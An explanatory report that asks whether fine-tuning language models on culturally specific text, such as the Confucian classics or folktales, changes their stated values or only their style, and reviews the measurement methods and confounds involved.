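# Does fine-tuning on culturally specific text change a language model's stated values or only its style?

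## The question and the usual experiment

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. Researchers have fine-tuned models on scripture, folktales, proverbs or national survey answers to bring them closer to one culture or tradition, and have then checked whether the models' answers to questions about values changed. The answers often change, but it is still unclear whether the values in the text caused the change or only its style.

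A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. A research group uses a question from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to ask a general-purpose chat model to choose up to five qualities from a list of eleven that children can learn at home. The group asks 100 times, and the model chooses obedience 20 times. The group then fine-tunes the model on the Confucian classics and their commentaries, which repeatedly emphasize the respect children owe their parents. When the group asks the same question another 100 times, the model chooses obedience 60 times. The group concludes that the model has acquired Confucian values about the family.

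That may be right, but the two numbers do not establish it. They would look the same if the model had picked up an old-fashioned, moralising style that makes the word "obedience" likely, or if the extra training had disrupted its earlier habits in a way unrelated to Confucius.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text (strictly, to the next token, which may be a piece of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and smaller shares to "your" and "that". To produce text, software draws one word from these probabilities, adds it to the opening, and runs the model again. A model answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model makes "Charles"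 very probable, and once "Charles" is added, it makes "Darwin" very probable. A model's answer to a survey question about obedience likewise depends on which words or numbers are probable after the question.

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of general text, in a stage called pretraining. At each position in the text, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. Jurafsky and Martin describe the simplest form of fine-tuning as continuing this process as if the new text came at the end of the pretraining data.

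This procedure does not separate what a text recommends from how its author worded it. When a model is trained on the Confucian commentaries, the same adjustments make it more likely to reproduce their judgements about parents and their archaic vocabulary, frequent maxims and sentence length.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint two failures from early work with GPT, OpenAI's model family. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, about gravity. When told to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence in English, with the dog crossing the road. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning,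 and usually then on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Chatbots use instruction-tuned models of this kind.

Whether a model is instruction-tuned matters in value experiments. A base model has no settled way of replying to a questionnaire, so its answer may depend heavily on what sort of document the prompt resembles. Instruction tuning gives a model a settled way of replying, but further fine-tuning on many pages of prose with no questions or answers may weaken that habit, whatever the prose is about.

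Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, which is expensive for a large model. Many cultural fine-tunes use low-rank adaptation instead, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, large tables of numbers. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's article on the method, sets out, LoRA substitutes for each matrix W the sum

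W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Let B be 4,096 by 16 and A be 16 by 4,096 (engineers would call this rank 16), and the add-on holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. B starts out as all zeros, so before training W′ equals W, and any later difference between the two models lies in the add-on.

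Training a LoRA add-on takes little computing. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained theirs on fewer than 1,200 examples in under fifteen minutes on a single graphics processor. One server can also keep many add-ons ready for the same underlying model, so a developer could in principle maintain one per community. However, Thinking Machines notes that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once the training set outgrows what the add-on can store, so a weak effect from a very large corpus may reflect the size of the add-on and not the text.

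### How researchers collect stated values

Stated values are the positions a model gives or prefers when asked what is good, right or important. Researchers often take such questions from the World Values Survey because it comes with human answers. By its own account, the survey began in 1981 and has reached almost 120 societies, interviewing representative national samples with a standard questionnaire on topics including religion, work, family and politics. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that its seventh wave had 93,728 respondents in 64 countries. An eighth began in January 2024, according to the *World Values Survey* page of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies.

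Several items in the seventh-wave questionnaire relate to parents. Besides the list of children's qualities, respondents rate on a four-point scale whether making their parents proud has been one of their main goals in life, and on a five-point scale whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Social scientists use these items to compare countries, and UK Values' *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* does so for Britain. Interviewers must read each question exactly as written and in the set order, without clarifying it, and must explain that there are no right or wrong answers.

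With a language model, a prompt replaces the interviewer, and researchers have more freedom in writing it. They commonly ask the model to imitate a survey respondent. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) drew 1,000 real respondents per culture from the survey data, put each one's demographic details in the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the user's text), and asked 44 questions about social values and norms, for 44,000 answers per culture. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) also supplied a respondent's profile and asked for a single whole number on the question's scale. The one pretrained base model it tested had no chat format, so it received the same content as plain text to complete.

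A researcher can also ask the question without a profile. The answer is then closer to the model's default, whereas an answer given with a profile is the model's portrayal of how such a person would reply. Answers given with a profile can change without a change in the default.

Czolgowski and Iyasele measured the distance between the model's answers and human answers to a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. For each point from 1 to 9, they took the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers at or below that point, then averaged the nine gaps. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that everyone chose one end of the scale and the model always chose the other. If every person in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 5, the distance would be 5/9, or about 0.56. Researchers interpret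 a drop in this distance after fine-tuning as better cultural alignment, although it compares only the distributions of answers.

Moral dilemmas and political questionnaires are the other usual instruments. *Recent Work*, a research group's summary of its own projects, describes giving several models the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) and the Heinz dilemma (whether a man may steal a drug he cannot afford to save his dying wife). The group had the models explain their reasoning and sorted the explanations with schemes from moral psychology, including Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. It has also used a dozen political ideology scales. Models answer a dilemma with a paragraph and a survey item with a number, so a change of wording is easier to mistake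 for a change of view in responses to dilemmas.

### Before and after

In the usual experiment, researchers fine-tune a model once on one cultural corpus, meaning a body of text that comes from or describes one culture or tradition, and ask it the same questions before and after. The corpora vary. *Recent Work* lists six LoRA models trained on 100 million tokens of religious texts. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) covers ten combinations of language and country with three kinds of material: World Values Survey answers, Wikipedia articles, and a collection of social norms with everyday situations that illustrate them.

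When survey answers are the training text, a careful design keeps some questions out of training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* divided 21 survey questions into two non-overlapping sets and drew 100,000 pairs of respondent and question from 12 countries for training, with 10,000 for testing. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on their chosen demographic groups' answers to other questions and kept the question about God out of the training data. Holding questions back guards against a model that has memorised the answers. It is less effective against a model that has learned general patterns in survey replies, such as how often people choose the end of a scale, because those patterns would also help on held-out questions.

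### Four premises

Getting from "the answers moved" to "the values in the text moved them" takes four premises.

1. The answers changed.
2. Training on any other text would not have changed them as much.
3. Other text in the same register (the way of using language that goes with a situation, such as a sermon or a news report) would not have changed them as much either.
4. The new answers express a position, and not a format, a familiar vocabulary or a borrowed character.

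If all four hold, the best remaining explanation is the corpus's value content, meaning what it says or implies about what is good, right or important. Each of the four can fail, and a before-and-after comparison is direct evidence only about the first.

Even the claim that the answers changed is less certain than it looks. A model's answers are random draws, so two rounds of questions to one unchanged model will also differ. In the invented case, the rise from 20 lists to 60 is far too large to be explained this way, but a rise from 20 to 28 could be chance. With 100 draws in each round, an unchanged model would show a gap of 8 or more, in either direction, nearly one time in five. Asking more often reduces this error, but not the error that comes from the training run, which also makes random choices. These are fixed by a number called the seed, and another seed might have produced a model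 that answers differently.

Even if the change is real, the cultural content of the texts may not have caused it. Fine-tuning on car-repair manuals also alters a model's parameters and may loosen the habits that instruction tuning gave it. If obedience appeared in 50 of 100 lists after fine-tuning on the manuals, the Confucian texts could account for at most ten points of the forty-point rise.

Register is harder to separate from a text's message, because readers take in both together. A student who spends the summer reading Victorian sermons on temperance might write home in such a solemn, admonishing tone that her family thinks she has given up drink, but sermons on almsgiving would have given her letters the same tone. Old moral prose of many schools often mentions duties, fathers and commands, and a model trained on any of it might name obedience more often. Even a treatise against obedience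 to parents could have this effect, since it has to keep using the word. That treatise differs from the Confucian one in its stance, the writer's visible commitment for or against something. Counting the lists that mention obedience cannot show whether the model's answers follow the stance of the text it was trained on.

Fine-tuning may teach a model a persona, the character it writes as, with the knowledge and opinions that go with it. The model may then answer a question about child-rearing as a stern patriarch would, without applying those views elsewhere. Two more mundane explanations deserve as much suspicion. Obedience is the last of the eleven qualities in the questionnaire, so a fine-tune that made the model likelier to pick from the end of a list would raise the score for obedience without changing what the model writes about parents. And if the word "obedience" is frequent in the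 training text, the model may become likelier to use it wherever it fits.

### What is at stake for builders

People who build models for particular communities turn to fine-tuning because general models serve those communities poorly. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, attribute part of the problem to training data, which contains less explicit cultural content in the stages after pretraining, when developers concentrate on mathematics, code and reasoning. Czolgowski and Iyasele worry about hiring systems and public chatbots that misrepresent the opinions of the groups they serve. Religious communities have begun their own tests. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on researchers from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities who studied when people expect religion to appear in answers about topics such as grief, marriage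 and addiction. The researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them, and a model that has only learned devout vocabulary could easily fail to do this.

Suppose a Confucian association commissions the model from the opening case to advise families on caring for ageing parents. If fine-tuning changed only the model's style, families will get the old advice in the language of the classics, and may trust it more for that reason. If any text would have produced the same change, the association paid scholars to assemble a corpus it did not need, and the model may also have lost some of its earlier caution. The model might keep its Confucian character while users write about filial duty but lose it when one of them pastes in a care-home contract. If fine-tuning does change the model's values, the model may adopt the classics' views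 on the place of wives along with their respect for parents, and many of the association's present members would not want it to repeat those views.

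## Value content, stance, register and genre

Texts in a Confucian corpus would relate in different ways to the values the corpus is supposed to teach. Four short invented examples show the range of these relationships.

- A proverb: "Carry your elder's basket today, for tomorrow your own will be heavy."
- Plain exposition: "Adults should help older people with heavy work. Those who live long enough will need the same help."
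- A folktale: "Long ago an old man sent his grandson to the well. A fox on the rim told the boy that the water was deeper at night, so he waited for dark and drew up the moon in his bucket. By morning the bucket was empty."
- An encyclopedia entry: "Filial duty is the obligation of children towards their parents. In Confucian thought it covers obedience, material support and mourning. Some Chinese reformers of the early twentieth century rejected it."

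Topic is what a text is about. The proverb, the exposition and the encyclopedia entry are all about what the young owe the old, while the folktale is about a boy, a fox and a well. The proverb and the exposition have the same value content, including the reason for helping. The encyclopedia entry is about a value but recommends nothing. Changing "rejected it" to "rightly rejected it" would give the entry a stance without changing its topic.

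Researchers who label text for values have had to make a similar distinction. Entrants in Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), a competition for text-analysis software, first detected which human values each sentence refers to, and then whether the reference attains or constrains the value. The first task alone is not enough to identify stance, since a program that only counted mentions of filial duty would score the encyclopedia entry as high as a Confucian sermon. The second task comes closer, but a reporter who writes that a man evicted his widowed mother describes a breach of filial duty without taking a side.

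### Register, genre and style

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat register, genre and style as ways of looking at a text, so one text can be analysed in all three ways. To describe a register, an analyst sets out the situation in which people use a kind of text, finds the words and structures that are common in it, and explains why the situation favours them. Friends talking face to face ask many questions and often say "I" and "you" because they are addressing each other about their own lives. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and does little of this. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions, with more pronouns in conversation and more nouns in news.

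Genre is the set of conventions that shape a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A genre feature may occur only once, often at the beginning or end, and is there more by custom than by need. Style features, like register features, run through the whole text, but they reflect the taste of an author or a period. In the invented folktale, "Long ago" is a genre feature. The impersonal definitions in the encyclopedia entry belong to its register, because someone looking up a term wants facts and has no interest in the writer. If the same entry had appeared in 1880 with longer sentences and more semicolons, those differences would be mostly style.

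Fine-tuning adjusts a model at every word, so it trains the model far more on a feature that runs through a text than on one that occurs once. A thousand folktales contain a thousand openings like "Long ago" and many tens of thousands of past-tense verbs. A fable's moral, if stated, is usually a single closing sentence. If a researcher cuts fables into excerpts before training, nearly every excerpt will have the register, but few will include the stated moral.

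The analyst decides how broadly to define a register. Biber and Conrad give textbooks, linguistics textbooks and graduate textbooks in sociolinguistics as examples of progressively narrower registers. For a Confucian corpus, the register could be moral prose in general, commentaries on the classics, or commentaries on filial duty. The narrowest definition includes the topic and probably the stance, so a text could not have different values and still belong to the same register.

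*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of software that rewrites text in another style, reports no consensus on how genre, register and style differ. It follows a common convention in which genres are culturally recognised categories, such as novels and technical manuals, and registers are patterns of language that arise in particular situations. A formal register can therefore occur in a sonnet as well as in academic prose.

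The standard method for measuring register also measures part of stance. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) describes the method, which Biber introduced in 1988. He counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in texts from 23 spoken and written genres and found which features rise and fall together. The features include stance markers, the words and constructions writers use to show their attitude. A comparison corpus matched to sermons on all 67 features would therefore also match part of their stance.

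| Text | Topic | Value content | Stance | Register | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverb | Duty to elders | The young should help the old | In favour | Spoken advice | Proverb |
| Plain exposition | Duty to elders | The young should help the old | In favour | Expository prose | Short essay |
| Folktale | A boy, a fox, a well | None stated | None | Storytelling | Folktale |
| Encyclopedia entry | Filial duty | Reports other people's values | Neutral | Reference prose | Encyclopedia entry |

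The proverb and the exposition are nearly a matched pair, meaning two texts that differ in only one chosen feature, but they differ in both register and genre. The exposition and the encyclopedia entry are both plain informative prose and differ mainly in stance. The folktale's "none stated" is the least certain cell in the table, because the boy goes to the well when his grandfather sends him, and a reader looking for a value could find respect for elders in that.

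*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a paper on natural language processing, divides the matter differently. It lists four ways in which cultures differ and software can be biased. "Linguistic form and style" covers register, genre and style together. "Aboutness", the subjects that people in a culture care to discuss, is close to topic, and "objectives and values" is close to value content. "Common ground", the knowledge that members of a culture assume in one another, such as how a wedding proceeds, has no column in the table. It matters for fine-tuning because a model can learn what mourners wear without coming to think that mourning is important.

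A later classification in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) separates values from norms and morals, the rules that govern behaviour. It gives filial obedience as an example of a norm and puts styles, registers and genres in a single category. In this report, value content covers both values and norms, because survey questions about parents and children mix the two.

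### Whether content can be separated from form

The table has separate columns for value content and register, and there is a serious argument that the two cannot be fully separated.

1. Some forms carry values themselves.
2. Rewriting a text neutrally, without those forms, therefore removes part of its message.
3. So no rewrite isolates pure content.

The first premise is well supported. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that formality levels in Japanese reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society. A writer who uses an honorific form for a father has therefore placed him above his son before making any claim about fathers. Imperatives in scripture have a similar effect. "Honour thy father and thy mother" implies a speaker with the authority to command, which "it is good to honour one's parents" does not. Ending a fable with a moral implies that stories are a means of instruction, whatever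 the moral is.

The same survey also contains a case that limits the premise. Offering help in the imperative is normal in Polish, but in English it would sound rude, and a speaker would use a question instead. The social meaning of the imperative therefore depends on a community's conventions. This limit matters little for a model trained on English scripture, because commands are linked to authority throughout its training text.

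The second premise is easiest to see in proverbs. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) pairs an Arabic proverb, literally "He who does not know a falcon will roast it", with the English "You never miss the water till the well runs dry", because both mean that people should appreciate what is valuable. But the falcon also stands for prestige in Arab cultures, an association the water in the English proverb lacks. A plain version, such as "people often fail to recognise valuable things", keeps the lesson but loses the prestige.

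Alshaalan and colleagues tested on a larger scale how much survives translation. They had four language models write short stories from each of 414 proverbs across 15 languages, once from the original and once from a translation, producing 6,346 pairs of stories. The stories within pairs differed only modestly on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The researchers also scored how closely each character was associated with words such as "leader" and "dominant" rather than "weak" and "victim". In some pairs, the lesson was the same but different characters had power and initiative. The researchers chose these examples because the stories were similar in meaning but differed in their characters' roles, so the examples show that such shifts occur but not how common they are.

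If both premises hold, the conclusion follows, and nobody can reduce the Confucian commentaries to pure value without form. But an experiment only needs features that can vary independently. A nutritionist cannot serve protein without calories either, but can still compare two diets with equal calories and different amounts of protein. A researcher could similarly use sermons that urge obedience, sermons that urge independence, and plain essays that urge each. If the model's answers follow the advice in both registers, the advice is having an effect.

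Some evidence suggests that values can survive a change of wording. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) reports, from texts labelled for moral content, that moral meaning carries over into another language. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had people write the morals of 14 stories, each available in 14 languages. Two readers' morals were not significantly more or less alike when they read a machine translation than when they read the original language (p = 0.213). However, the stories were Wikipedia plot summaries, which had already lost most of the novelist's style, so the result is better evidence about translation than about register.

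Researchers cannot separate register from values when the two cannot vary independently. In a language with obligatory honorifics, there may be no natural way to speak of one's father without marking his rank, so an experiment could not include honorific prose about him that shows no deference. Even where a comparison text exists, holding the register fixed cancels out any values the register itself carries, because they appear in both arms of the comparison. Suppose that honorific prose about gardening raised the Confucian model's obedience score from 20 to 35, and honorific prose about parents raised it to 60. Researchers would attribute the first 15 points to register, although deference is part of what the classics teach. Whether those points count as style or as values depends on the definition, and more data would not settle it, but researchers can at least state which definition they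 used.

### Measuring the value content of a corpus

A researcher has to know what values a corpus contains before asking whether they changed a model. The easiest method is to count words from a list that links vocabulary to moral concerns. Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025), in *Probing Narrative Morals*, point out that when an earlier study of folktales did this, the words that contributed most to the authority score included "father", "emperor" and "servant". These may just be the people who turn up in folktales, in which case the count measures topic rather than values.

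Mitran and colleagues replaced the word list with a questionnaire about what characters do. They used 2,697 English-language folktales from 55 countries, averaging 1,916 words. The language model GPT-4o identified each tale's main character and answered 16 questions about that character's actions on a scale from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The questions cover the five areas of Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). They include whether the character's actions show respect for authority and whether they involve betraying someone. A separate rating places the character between villain and hero. This rating is useful for stance because a tale may celebrate a trickster who lies to everyone, and the answers about conduct would reflect only the lying.

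To check the method, five trained students rated 50 of the tales. Their agreement was moderate at best, with a coefficient of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' average ratings at between 0.56 and 0.66 for care, fairness and loyalty, but at only 0.32 for authority and 0.36 for purity, the two foundations on which the students also disagreed most. According to the background in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, religious people and collectivist cultures tend to rate authority, loyalty and purity highly, so the method is weakest on some of the values that religious or Confucian text is most likely to contain.

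GPT-4o's ratings of moral content were also higher than the students', by 0.35 of a point on average. Mitran and colleagues subtracted the average excess for each foundation, which corrects the overall level but not the errors on individual tales. They report that all but 37 of the tales (98.6 per cent) involve at least one foundation, and 76.8 per cent involve three or more. By this measure, even the invented story about the fox might have value content, since a rater could mark the boy's errand as somewhat relevant to authority.

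The regional comparison is a limited guide to a culture's values. About two-thirds of the variation between regions lay along a single dimension, which mostly separated tales of good conduct from tales of bad conduct. Asian and Slavic tales scored higher on positive items, and African and Oceanic tales scored higher on negative ones. The method can therefore distinguish a corpus of kind and loyal heroes from a corpus of cheats, but it has more difficulty distinguishing a corpus that promotes obedience from one that promotes fairness. The regional samples are also very unequal, with 603 Germanic tales and only 32 from South America.

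Another approach is to ask directly for the moral. *MORABLES* (2025), a collection of fables paired with their morals for testing language models, notes that a moral often arises from the whole narrative and not from a particular passage. Deleting a fable's last line will therefore not always remove its lesson. The largest models did well at the basic task of matching fables to morals, but altered versions showed that they relied on memorised fables and on the position of the answer options. A model's accuracy on famous fables may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on obscure ones.

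Readers also draw different morals from the same story. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a hard-working ant refuses to share its food, and Wu and Piper suggest that readers might conclude either that hard work pays off or that those with resources should share. To measure this variation, they collected three morals for each of their 14 stories in each of the 14 languages, 588 in all. On a measure where identical meanings score 1, two morals for the same story by readers of different languages scored 0.42. Readers who shared a language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, and at most a small part of it was due to culture.

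The morals that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote for stories resembled the human-written morals more than the human-written ones resembled each other. Wu and Piper interpret this as the models having found the middle of the human range. The models' morals also varied less across languages than people's did. A researcher who uses such a model to label a cultural corpus will probably get the most common reading of each story. Readings peculiar to one community are the most likely to be lost, though they may be the reason for using the corpus.

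### Style classifiers and the Bible

Researchers also need to measure whether a fine-tuned model has picked up a style. They often use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell one style from another. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers recognise style or just the subject matter that happens to go with it. The classifier had to identify which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. Bible translations suit this test because translators have worded the same verses differently.

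They controlled how much content the translations shared in the training data with a number, α, defined as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here S is the translation and C is the identity of the passage. H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a randomly drawn text comes from, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the passage removes. At α = 0 no passage appears in more than one translation, so knowing the passage identifies the translation. At α = 1 every translation contains the same passages, so knowing the passage doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

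With 1,000 passages and two translations of 500 passages each, an intermediate value of α = 0.4 means that the translations share 200 passages and each has 300 that the other lacks. A text drawn at random has a 40 per cent chance of being a shared passage, which is equally likely to be in either translation, and a 60 per cent chance of being a passage found in only one. Knowing the passage therefore removes 60 per cent of the uncertainty about the translation, which gives α = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

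With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9 per cent of the time on test data of the same kind, but only 55.3 per cent of the time on test data at α = 1, where guessing would give 50. It had learned which passages belonged to which label and very little about the translators. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between about 86 and 89 per cent on every kind of test data. Anyone who tested each classifier only on data like its training data would have thought the first one was better.

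Liu and colleagues then tested what the classifiers had retained by using a classifier's internal representation of a passage to find the same passage in another translation. They succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time with classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10 per cent with those trained at α = 1. The success rate fell gradually during training, and fell faster the more content the translations shared.

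These results partly support the reply to the inseparability argument, because a program can learn differences in wording between versions of the same passages. But "the same content" here means the same verses. If one translator made a commandment sterner than another did, the sternness would count as style in this design, and proponents of the inseparability argument would dispute that classification. The experiment also used only one kind of classifier, RoBERTa-large, and Liu and colleagues say that Bible translations do not cover differences of register or genre.

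An ordinary cultural corpus is close to α = 0, because the Confucian commentaries share no passages with the modern prose that a researcher might compare them with. A classifier trained on those two sets could score highly by relying on mentions of fathers, sons and rites. If it labeled a fine-tuned model's writing as Confucian in style, the model might only be mentioning parents more often.

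## When a changed answer is a changed value

The Bible classifier had mostly learned which passages went with which label, though it seemed to have learned style. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they measure a model's opinions, because any method of inferring a position from the model's output also picks up its vocabulary, answer format and willingness to answer. Fine-tuning can change each of these without changing the position.

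### Three ways to read a position

The simplest method is to give the model multiple-choice survey questions and compare its picks with human answers. But a pick also depends on habits unrelated to the question, such as favouring one letter or the middle of a scale, and some models decline to pick. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found both refusals and a preference for the middle when they told small open models to answer as a person from a given country. Llama refused 10 per cent of the time after a one-line instruction and 30 per cent after a detailed profile of the country's typical views. Qwen gave a 5 or a 6 out of 10 in 40 per cent of its answers. Fine-tuning that only made a model refuse less or choose the middle less often would move the average and look like a change of opinion. Political questionnaires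 given after fine-tuning have the same weakness.

In a free-text test, the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options, and a second language model, the judge, scores the answer against a rubric. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used a judge to test whether training had made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more compassionate towards animals. The test, ANIMA, has 26 questions on subjects such as agriculture, wildlife management and research ethics. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 ethical dimensions apply, and the score is the average. Refusals score badly, so a model cannot do well by avoiding the subject.

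A judge model can pass an answer for its vocabulary rather than its reasoning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the model on synthetic reports that deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", and a judge might pass an answer because it contains them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the reports and judged the answers, so it was probably marking prose that resembled its own. Nobody knows whether this raised the scores, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh had not yet compared the judge's marks with those of human raters. One way to find out would be to paraphrase every answer into plain words before the judge sees it.

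The third method needs no writing from the model. The researcher prepares two answers, say one for obedience and one against, and compares how probable the model makes each of them after the question. For a question q and an answer a made of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ, the length-normalised score is

score(a | q) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one token, given the question and the answer so far. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each added token lowers the total, which penalizes long answers. A four-token answer in which every token has probability 0.5 totals −2.77, while a ten-token answer in which every token has probability 0.6 totals −5.11, so the short answer scores higher. Dividing by n, the number of tokens, gives −0.69 and −0.51, so the long answer scores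 higher, which is the right result if the aim is to find which wording is more probable per token under the model.

Scoring answers by their average log-probability can confuse vocabulary with stance. After training on the Confucian commentaries, "A son must heed his father" may gain on "Kids can make up their own minds" because it sounds like the commentaries. Perplexity has the same problem because it is the exponential of the negative of that score. A researcher could separate wording from stance with four answers, one for obedience and one against it, each written in both archaic and modern wording. If both archaic answers gain on both modern ones by the same amount, the model has picked up the wording. If the answers for obedience gain on those against it in both wordings, the style of the answers cannot explain the shift.

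### Dilemmas in place of questionnaires

Dang and colleagues tried to get around refusals by turning survey questions into decisions. "How important is religion in your life?" became a dispute at work, in which a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones and the model must support the policy (A) or oppose it (B). They produced 600 such dilemmas, set in families, workplaces and legal matters, and did not ask the model to explain itself. They read the model's raw scores for the letters A and B, which it computes just before producing an answer, and calculated

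P = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

Here z₁ is the score for the letter assigned to one pole of a value scale, such as the secular pole, and z₂ is the score for the other letter. The letters were assigned at random so that any bias toward the letter A would average out. P is 0.73 when the scores are 3 and 2, and also when they are −7 and −8, although in the second case the model might have been about to refuse. The formula therefore always yields a position, even for a model that would not have taken one.

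The dilemmas only partly track human values. Two people and a language model checked the 300 test dilemmas and, by majority vote, judged 296 of them relevant, balanced and realistic. In a harder test, 65 people in Vietnam answered both the original questions and the matched dilemmas. For six of the ten values, the two sets of answers agreed to a statistically significant degree. For the other four, 65 people may be too few to show the link, or the dilemma may measure something else. For example, someone might oppose the holiday policy because they dislike paperwork.

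The models also looked more secular and more individualistic in the dilemmas than in the direct questionnaire, with no training in between. A model's apparent position therefore depends partly on the instrument, and a before-and-after comparison that uses one instrument is no more reliable than that instrument.

Dang and colleagues then tried to move the models along one value scale at a time. They used two scales that social scientists derive from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to personal freedom and tolerance. For each scale, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activations when it read one option and when it read the opposite one. They then added a multiple of that average to the activations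 while the model answered. This method, called activation steering, involves no further training.

Pushing a model along one scale also moved it along the other. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement, and they found it again with written country profiles and with profiles and steering combined. The two scales are correlated in human answers too, so the models may have absorbed a real pattern in what people believe. If the Confucian association's model gives more traditional answers about parents, it may also give less tolerant answers on matters that the commentaries never mention. A researcher who finds movement on both scales should not count it as two independent pieces of evidence.

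### When the average moves and the spread shrinks

Suppose that half the people in a country answer 2 when asked how important God is in their lives, and half answer 8. A model that always answers 10 is 0.56 away from them on the measure Czolgowski and Iyasele used. If fine-tuning makes it always answer 5, the distance drops to 0.33. By the usual standard, the model is now better aligned with the culture, even though nobody in the country answered 5.

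*The Limits of Simulated Societies* shows something close to this in real models. Its deviation ratio is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 means the model gives the same answer for every respondent profile. Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, had an average ratio of 1.22. The first stage of instruction tuning cut the ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy, the share of individual answers predicted exactly, by 0.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning a later version of that model on survey answers raised accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent and cut the ratio from 0.64 to 0.50.

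The ratio varied widely between countries. It was 0.11 for Nigeria and between 0.70 and 0.87 for Western, rich and democratic countries. Drawing answers more randomly did not bring the variety back. When the researcher raised the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1, only 3.7 per cent of the answers changed and the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51.

Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6 per cent, and always giving each country's most common answer would score 63.2 per cent. This helps to explain the gain in accuracy, because a model can improve by giving the majority answer more often, without learning why any individual holds a view.

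Variation between countries shrinks too. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on survey answers from 14 countries. They measured diversity by giving a model profiles of people from two different countries, asking both the same question and averaging how far apart the two answers were. People scored 37.9 and the untuned models between 17.5 and 31.2. After fine-tuning, every model scored below 11, even though every model's alignment score rose. The worst case was Gemma-2, which gained about two points of alignment but fell from 17.5 to 0.5 on diversity, meaning it gave almost the same answers whichever country the profile named.

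Part of the cause is that the models settled on popular answers. When people were asked how often they attend religious services, 39 per cent chose the most popular option, and the fine-tuned models overwhelmingly chose it too. But Qwen-3, after fine-tuning on data that excluded the United States and Australia, mostly chose an option that only 6 per cent of people had picked. On rating scales, models tended to move towards the middle. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training compresses cultural differences into a small part of the network, and they support this by comparing which neurons were active before and after training.

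How much a narrow range of answers matters depends on the use. Someone simulating a national survey needs the full spread of answers. The Confucian association wants one adviser with one outlook, so a narrow range is not in itself a fault there. It still weakens the inference from score to values, because a model that gives the same answer for a Serbian and a Nigerian profile has learned something about surveys but very little about Serbia or Nigeria.

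### Four checks

People who value obedience can say so in different words, apply it to an unfamiliar dispute, explain why it matters, and still believe in it after studying an unrelated subject such as accounting. The same four expectations can help test whether a shift in a model's answers reflects a change in values.

1. It survives rewording, including wording that avoids the vocabulary of the training text.
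2. It appears in tasks unlike the training text.
3. The model gives reasons that fit its answers, and the same reasons predict its answers to new cases.
4. It lasts when developers train the model further on unrelated material.

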